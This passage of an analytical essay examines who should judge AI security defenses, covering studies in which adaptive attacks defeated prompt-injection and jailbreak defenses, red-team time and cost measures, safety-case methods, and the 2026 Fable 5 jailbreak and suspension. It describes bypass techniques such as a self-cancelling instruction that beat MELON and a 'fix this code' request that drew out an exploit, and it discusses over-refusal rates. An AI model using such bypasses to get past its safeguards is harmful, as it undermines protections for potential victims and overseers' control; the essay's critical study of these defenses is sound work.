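*k* × *p* × (*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*) × *z*.

With *k* at 100 (an invented figure) and the other numbers unchanged, the defense would be worth a loss of almost 48 percentage points. The formula also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. When a bank tightens its fraud detection, it saves money, but honest customers have their cards declined. If the bank alone decides how much harm those errors do, it may well underestimate it, and its customers could correct the estimate.

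### What real attackers do

Evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Academic attacks often use gradients, calculations that show which small changes to an input would mislead a model most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attacks among web pages that a security company's phishing detector was uncertain about in July 2022. They went through 4,600 pages to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. These used simple tricks, such as blurry logos (23 pages), cropping (20 pages) and misspellings of words like "password."

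Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some attackers had used gradients. Their sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions, since outsiders normally can't see or query the model.

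People who attack language models also use simple tricks, and these often work. In August 2026 the security team Cisco Talos described prompts it had recovered from criminals' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that many of the criminals just claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Talos concluded that the models' guardrails "did not provide much protection." Government-linked hackers have also posed as security experts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

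So a realistic view of attackers can support stronger defenses as well as weaker ones. But honest security testers also tell a model they have permission. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos finds it hard to see how developers can support legitimate testers and still keep criminals out. Those testers could at least tell a reviewer which refusals hinder them most, for example when responding to a break-in.

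Past attacks are also an imperfect guide to future ones. Attackers have little reason to use difficult methods while easy ones succeed, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers later. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers found 32% more malicious prompt injection attempts on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, though the attempts were still crude.

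### Ways to take part

Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. This means looking for ways their business could harm people's rights, consulting those at risk, acting on the findings and reporting what they did. For example, a vendor might talk to civil liberties groups before strengthening a police force's face recognition against attack. The principles are voluntary. An EU directive will make due diligence compulsory for some very large companies, but it mostly covers their own operations and suppliers rather than what customers do with a product.

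Human rights concerns have stopped some sales. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had refused to supply face recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras because it expected the police to stop innocent women and minorities too often. That decision, though, was about whether to sell the system, not how well to defend it.

The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring. Before first using a system, these deployers must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the harm those groups could suffer, and describe how they will respond if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The act encourages but does not require them to consult representatives of those groups. It also does not require them to examine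 defenses against attack, though a careful deployer could check whether a defense such as a border agency's mask detection rejects travelers with facial injuries.

Police forces register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, so protesters may never learn what an assessment found. The duty does not begin until December 2027, so it has no track record.

Outside testers could show reviewers how a defense affects people, but in the United States they have had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Siva Kumar and colleagues explained in 2018 that prosecutors might treat an altered image, or even a sticker on a stop sign, as code that damages a computer. Some courts had also held that breaking a company's terms of service could violate the act.

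The legal risk has since fallen. The Supreme Court read the act more narrowly in 2021, and the following year the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account, and it covers only research on security flaws. At the Princeton workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should also explicitly protect people who test for problems such as bias and discrimination. Otherwise, someone who gets past a face-recognition system's defense could have more legal protection than someone who shows that it locks out people with darker skin.

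Channels for reporting flaws are the best established of these arrangements. In coordinated disclosure, a common practice in software security, the person who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it before telling anyone else. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told the workshop that its programs had made AI models safer and reduced the legal risk to participants. The changes these channels have led to nearly always make defenses stronger, because companies pay people to find ways past the defenses. People who think a defense is too strict, or should not exist, need a channel that accepts that kind of complaint.

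Complaints of that sort persuaded Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible, but they came from researchers and safety experts who had a public audience and used no formal procedure. There is no well-known case of due diligence or an impact assessment leading a company to drop a defense for the sake of people who had no choice about whether the system was used on them.

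## Whether the makers of a defense can judge it

Developers know more than anyone else about how their defenses work, which is the best argument for letting them do the reviewing. But they have repeatedly judged a defense to be strong shortly before somebody broke it. Better tests could fix this if the problem was weak testing, but if the problem was that it is hard to attack one's own work properly, someone else needs to do the attacking.

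### Known attacks and new ones

Published attacks are the easiest for a maker to test with, but a real attacker can study the defense and adjust to it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Because the maker has to finish the defense before anyone can study it, the maker can only guess how attackers will respond to it.

Those guesses tend to favor the defense. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own open-source detectors for prompt injection, one of which looks for sudden changes in writing style. On examples he had generated himself, it caught every attack with no false alarms. He then tried it on 50 business documents not used in its design, and it caught none of the 30 that contained hidden instructions. When he attacked another detector using knowledge of its inner workings, its catches fell from 19 out of 20 to zero. So makers can find and publish such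 faults in their own defenses if they are willing to.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 well-known defenses for language models, which fall into four families. Three of the defenses use prompting, adding instructions or markers to the text the model reads. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, four use classifiers as filters, and two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, one of the last two, asks a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

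The researchers used four methods of attack, each of which proposes an attack, scores the result and revises it. Gradient methods calculate which words to change, though they are still unreliable for text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack by rewarding it for getting closer to success. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a program keeps the most promising ones.

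The fourth way was an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an AI agent to come across during its work, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They beat every challenge without being told whether a defense was in place.

Attack success rates were originally near zero in most cases, but they rose above 90% for most of the defenses. The rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. The table shows how the search attack did against defenses on two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the test.

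| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
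| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A maker who tested only that attack on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing.

Some of the defenses did help. PIGuard stopped 29% of the search attacks on Gemini, and Spotlighting made GPT-5 Mini noticeably harder to attack. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A maker that published only PIGuard's 0% attack success rate against the fixed attack would have overstated the defense's strength and omitted the drop in completed tasks.

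MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a request to summarize what it has read, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. On one open model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of the defense, it soon wrote an instruction that told any system writing a summary to ignore that instruction, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped only a little.

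The contest also shows how an average success rate can mislead. On each of the 29 tests that both people and the search attack tried, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. Yet most individual attempts failed. When MELON protected one of the Gemini models, only 0.3% of submissions got through. A defense's maker could truthfully publish that figure even though attackers had already found a way in.

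### Earlier rounds

Researchers who work on image classifiers had seen this happen several times. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of these worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker, and the three researchers broke six of them completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defenses.

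The 2020 round counts most against makers as judges of their own defenses, because the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work. They knew what a good test should look like but still failed to run one. The same thing has happened with prompt injection. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight published defenses it covered.

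Carlini took part in the 2017, 2018 and 2020 rounds and in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Tramèr took part in the 2020 round and in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Perhaps few people are very good at breaking defenses, in which case most companies will struggle to hire them.

One defense that survived in 2018 trained its model on new attacks that a program optimized during training. Nasr and colleagues consider this the only form of adversarial training that has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

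### Attackers and designers

Companies can still test their own defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* had several lead authors who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. They succeeded because they set out to break the defenses, most of which other people had designed. That favors separating the people who attack a defense from the people who design it, which a company can do internally by assigning the attacks to a team that doesn't answer to the product's managers.

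The study doesn't show that companies would make good use of such a team. Researchers get a paper out of breaking somebody else's defense, but an employee who breaks the company's new product may delay its launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes first testing the model on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written. On the high-risk biology prompts, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. That comparison exaggerates the progress because, as the company explains, the attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had kept out of Astra's training, so that Astra would face some unfamiliar attacks. It also used attackers that adapted to the model's answers, and it counted a defense as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

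OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks. Four outside firms with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is evidence in favor of internal testing, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and the firms may have started after it had fixed the worst problems.

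Even extensive internal testing can miss weaknesses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. A universal jailbreak still got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, some of them after release. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses.

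Makers may also underestimate how much a defense burdens users. In OpenAI's own biology test, wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. SecureBio, an outside organization, found a rise from 1% to 4.7% on its own set of harmless requests. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI tested the model alone and SecureBio tested it with additional safeguards. But biologists who use Astra will normally have those safeguards on, so SecureBio's figure is probably closer to what they experience.

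### One layer or the whole system

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested published methods one at a time, whereas a large developer combines several defenses and watches for suspicious accounts. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how many resources that would take. In practice, a company might ban an account before an automated search got far. It would have to act quickly, because the typical successful search on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed between 14 and 46 tries, depending on the defense.

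It is less clear how much protection several layers provide together. Nasr and colleagues report that stacking filters did not stop their attacks. Munirathinam's result was more encouraging, since 20 attacks that all got past one of his detectors failed against his full set. But he had tailored those attacks to that detector, and an attacker who targeted the whole set might do better.

Recent commercial models resist most automated attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of jailbreak with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted as they went, so a test with only fixed disguises would have missed the main remaining weakness.

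### How long a jailbreak takes

If determined experts can break every defense, a reviewer needs to know how much work it takes them. AISI measures the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The newer system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

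The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. But the comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, which developers defend unusually well. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer could therefore publish an accurate figure for its biology safeguards and still give customers the wrong idea about its other safeguards.

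More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI concludes that a system's resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defenses. By the time of the report, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

AISI's experts also had help that few attackers get. OpenAI has given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but automation could change that. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to break a system may become a poor measure of its safety.

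A more recent measure is the cost of an attack. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and that costs varied more than a hundredfold among the four models. A reviewer can compare a cost with a particular attacker's budget, which is hard to do with a success rate. For example, $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal gang.

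### Proofs and their limits

If makers could prove that their defenses worked, it would matter much less who tested them, since anyone with the training can check a proof. Proofs of this kind exist for some image classifiers. They have the form

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*.

Here *x* is an image, *f*(*x*) is the label the classifier gives it, and *δ* is the change an attacker makes. The size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values in the image. The guarantee is that no change of size *r* or less can alter the label, even if it comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet.

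In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out an exact guarantee for a method called randomized smoothing. The classifier looks at many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and goes with the most common answer. A small change to the image can't shift this vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, which must be more than half, then

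*r* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 90%, *r* is about 0.64, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. (In practice the share comes from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.)

A limit of 0.64 is small. If an attacker put a sticker on a road sign that covered 20 by 20 pixels of the image and changed each color value there by 0.5, the overall size of the change would be about 17, or 27 times the limit, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. The maker could extend the guarantee to larger changes by adding more noise, but noisier images are harder to classify, so the system would make more mistakes on ordinary ones. For changes with an overall size of up to 0.5, Cohen and his colleagues' classifier gave a provably stable and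 correct label to 49% of a standard set of photographs. Someone still has to decide whether 49% is enough, and whether real attackers would keep their changes that small. The guarantee can also apply to a wrong label, because it means only that the label will stay the same.

Language is harder still, because nobody has a good measure of how far apart two requests are. A small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while an attacker writing a jailbreak can reword an entire request and still be asking for the same thing.

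A proof also depends on its assumptions, and attackers look for ways around them. MELON's designers called it a "provable defense" in their paper's title, but an instruction containing a simple condition defeated it.

Some defenses against prompt injection have a firmer basis because the assistant plans all its actions from the user's request before it reads anything from outside, so hidden text can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail. But such an assistant can't do a job whose steps depend on what it reads, such as working through the requests in a manager's email. A proof that hidden text can't add actions doesn't determine whether the protection is worth that loss, and the people who need the assistant to read their email may judge that better than the company that wrote the proof.

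## How strong a defense must be, and who sets the standard

Experts can break nearly every defense, so someone has to decide how much protection is enough before a reviewer can judge whether a system has it. Researchers in Britain and the United States have worked out how a developer could set such a level and show that its safeguards meet it. The US government and Anthropic had no agreed level in June 2026, when they disputed whether a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify taking the model off the market.

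### The institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers start by turning their rules into requirements. If a usage policy forbids customers from carrying out cyberattacks with a model, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also specify the attacker, for example someone with no hacking experience and a month to spare, and state its assumptions.

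Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, including measures that keep the other safeguards up to date, such as regular retraining on new jailbreaks.

The developer then collects evidence. It can red-team the safeguards together or one at a time, test them on existing sets of harmful requests, or have AI models search for weaknesses. Existing requests are convenient but can be uninformative, as was the fixed attack that failed against GPT-5 Mini even without a defense.

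Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also plans when to test again. Finally, it writes a justification for why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in publishing this justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

None of the five steps specifies how strong a defense must be. A developer could require its safeguards to stop only people who make no effort to disguise their requests, and then prove in detail that they do. But because the requirement would be in writing, a critic could object that it was too weak.

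### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

To choose a sensible level, a developer needs to know how much harm its safeguards fail to prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could estimate this. (Three of the paper's six authors work at the institute.) Without safeguards, the developer's model could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year, below a threshold, *T*.

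Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely routes to an attack. Red team members then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer tracks how many requests each member fulfills as the hours pass. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. When a tester does something that would normally get them banned, the system notifies them and the developer adds time to their total. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

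The developer now has an estimate of how long an attacker would spend on getting past the safeguards. An "uplift model" converts that time into risk. In a simplified form, with attackers grouped by how long they would keep trying, the calculation is

*R* = Σ *n*(*t*) × *s*(*t*).

Here *n*(*t*) is the number of people a year who would spend time *t* on an attack before giving up, *s*(*t*) is their chance of success, and *R* is the expected number of successful attacks a year. The developer calculates *R* with and without its assistant. Safeguards reduce *R* because attackers who spend time on jailbreaks have less time for the attack. The table shows an invented example with 100 would-be attackers a year.

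| Invented figures | Chance of success, 90 people who quit after 3 months | Chance of success, 10 people who quit after 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.0059 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 2 months to evade | 0.005% | 0.4% | 0.0445 |

The unprotected assistant would add one successful attack every seven or eight years. With safeguards, it would add about one every 26 years (0.0386 a year). If the threshold were one added attack every 50 years, the developer could not release the assistant yet.

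Now suppose that 2 of the 100 people would persist for a year and 98 would quit after three months. The red team's results are the same, but the assistant adds only about one attack every 92 years, and the safeguards pass.

That number is a judgment, because nobody can measure how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would keep trying. The developer has to rely on a survey of specialists instead. The testers' hours, the requests they fulfilled, and the unprotected model's test results are measurements. The chance of success is part measurement and part judgment, since a test can show that a model gives good advice but not how often a novice would manage to follow it.

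Red-teaming also requires judgment. Specialists decide which requests represent an attack, and the developer has to argue that its testers are on average more competent than real novices. The developer may also have to guess how easily someone could get a new account by illegal means, because testers can't try those. A survey of specialists can't settle the threshold, because it is a value judgment.

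After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. The developer must repair safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches *T*. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, which they describe as an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

The case covers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the developer would need a separate argument about skilled groups. Even for novices, that budget makes the standard demanding. FAR.AI's search for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 ended at an estimated cost of $14,000, so it did not rule out a jailbreak that a novice could pay someone twice as much to find.

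The claim the developer defends also covers only harm, so a reviewer would need to set a separate limit on wrongful refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions other ways to reduce harm, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which would let a developer justify weaker safeguards.

This method relies on guesswork, but it gives a reviewer more to examine than a block rate does. A critic who thinks that 10 people, rather than 2, would persist for a year can change the number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

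### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 had more testing before its release than most models. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

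According to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites this documentation.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then got past one of its safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

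On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all users, which the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

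On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would turn up, and it argued that if officials recalled every model that had one, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

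The government gave its side mainly through David Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

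That last point is the better argument for caution. Anthropic compared models on the flaws that Amazon had happened to report. This shows what the technique had produced so far, but not what it might produce if somebody made the same request about harder code that only a model as capable as Mythos could crack. The government could reasonably have wanted to know this before leaving the model on sale. But it has not publicly shown that the technique could do more, and by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

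Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also needs qualifying. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Under that list, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk and mostly allowed, though the classifiers still block a large share of such requests as a precaution. Developing exploits is high-risk. Most of what Amazon obtained was therefore low-risk, but the safeguards should have blocked the one exploit.

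Outside critics mostly thought the government had overreacted. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish," and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that it could discourage companies from being open with officials about their models. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, but blamed the company for raising alarm about its own models to attract attention and for trying to write its industry's rules after the alarm backfired. CNAS objected that there was no process for deciding how serious a jailbreak is.

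The shutdown was also the strictest safeguard possible, because it blocked every request to Fable 5, harmful or not, for nineteen days. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5.

Much of what the press reported about those days comes from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals | Anthropic; an unnamed US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg |
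| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Anthropic, after reviewing Amazon's report |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, from its own tests |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, in a public post |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials on June 11 | Press reports, according to Nolan |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source, speaking to Politico |
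| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model | One unnamed source close to Anthropic |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, speaking to Semafor |

The last claim would matter most if true, because it would mean a real adversary was already using the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with governments.

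### What the fix achieved

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the rest, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in wrongly blocked coding requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained during the first release that the model was too restrictive.

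Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, a blocked user can get the same result from Opus 4.8, and the new classifier makes programmers' work harder while barely hindering an attacker. The classifier would be worth having only if the technique could have drawn something more dangerous out of Fable 5, and Anthropic denied that it could. Anthropic's own defense therefore suggests that the fix was hardly necessary, even though the block rate supports the claim that it is adequate.

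Anthropic also reported that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing center, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's assessment, and it includes no numbers. If it is accurate, the Commerce Department's order looks odd, because CAISI is part of that department and its testers would have thought highly of the same safeguards whose failure led the department to act.

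ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the two weeks his officials spent working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." He used the language of a licensing authority, although the president's executive order of June 2 expressly did not create a licensing scheme. He did not explain what the model had to achieve for approval, so the next developer in this position can't tell from his remarks how strong its safeguards need to be.

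### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drew the same lesson and proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It first outlined four criteria on June 30, 2026, and published a fuller draft in July. The model was CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

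The July draft rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up should mean a problem several times as serious. An assessor scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily somebody could find it. The scores add up to a provisional rating, which the assessor can raise if, for example, no quick repair is possible, but can't lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops scoring.

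The latest version is the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, published in November 2026. Each component now gets a score from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that capability gain and capability scope together measure how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely somebody is to use it. The final rating, from low to critical, combines these scores, and capability gain sets its lower and upper limits. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

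Like its predecessor, the Forum's scale covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak for biological weapons would need a different one.

The Amazon finding is a good test of the scale because its rating depends almost entirely on one disputed fact. The second column below shows the scores based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same. The third shows the scores if the technique would also have let an attacker use Fable 5 almost as if it had no safeguards. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor might change the lower three by a point.

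| Component | Anthropic is right | The technique reaches further | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 0 means no improvement on existing tools; 3 means similar to an unprotected model |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | It exposed several flaws and produced one exploit, but did not work across unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | The request was simple, but a person would still have to turn the output into an attack |
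| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | The press soon described the request |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 9 | |

In Anthropic's version, the total of 6 doesn't matter because a zero for capability gain keeps the overall rating at the lowest level. The rating is also CJS-0 under the July draft. If the technique reached further, the finding would rank among the more serious ones, and the government's alarm would look much more reasonable.

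The score for ease of discovery also depends on the date of the assessment. On June 11, probably few people outside Amazon and the government knew the technique, so an assessor might have given it a 1. News coverage of the order then spread the idea. Techzine reported that the prompt was simply "fix this code."

An independent laboratory could have settled the disputed score by testing the request on harder code with both Fable 5 and its rivals. CNAS proposes a similar arrangement, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry before rating the danger. They would also assess whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. The government would choose a proportionate response, from a patch to the withdrawal of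 public access.

### Measuring against what attackers already have

Both company-written scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have rated as severe, but one that did so today would rate as zero because every scanner detects it.

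This is sensible but limited. Blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them, and it annoys honest users a good deal. Considering what attackers can get elsewhere also gives a reviewer a reason to reject a defense as unnecessary, which a block rate cannot do.

But the comparison also makes each company's failures look smaller when its rivals are careless. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at estimated costs of about $58 and $278. If a poorly protected model can already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds no new capability and scores zero. Every developer could then truthfully rate its own jailbreak as harmless because other developers' models already give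 the same help. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to write Amazon's exploit were Anthropic's own, so a company's earlier releases can also lower the rating of its next jailbreak.

A second, absolute score could record how much harm the unlocked capability could do, regardless of whether other systems offer it. A regulator could then see when safeguards had slipped across the whole industry.

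### Whether companies should write the scale

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit, but its six member companies run it. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board of executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole (2026), described it to Congress as "industry-supported." Just after the government took Anthropic's model off the market, the company proposed a scale on which, by Anthropic's own tests, the offending jailbreak scores zero. A few months later, the Forum published a framework that Tom's Hardware finds "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

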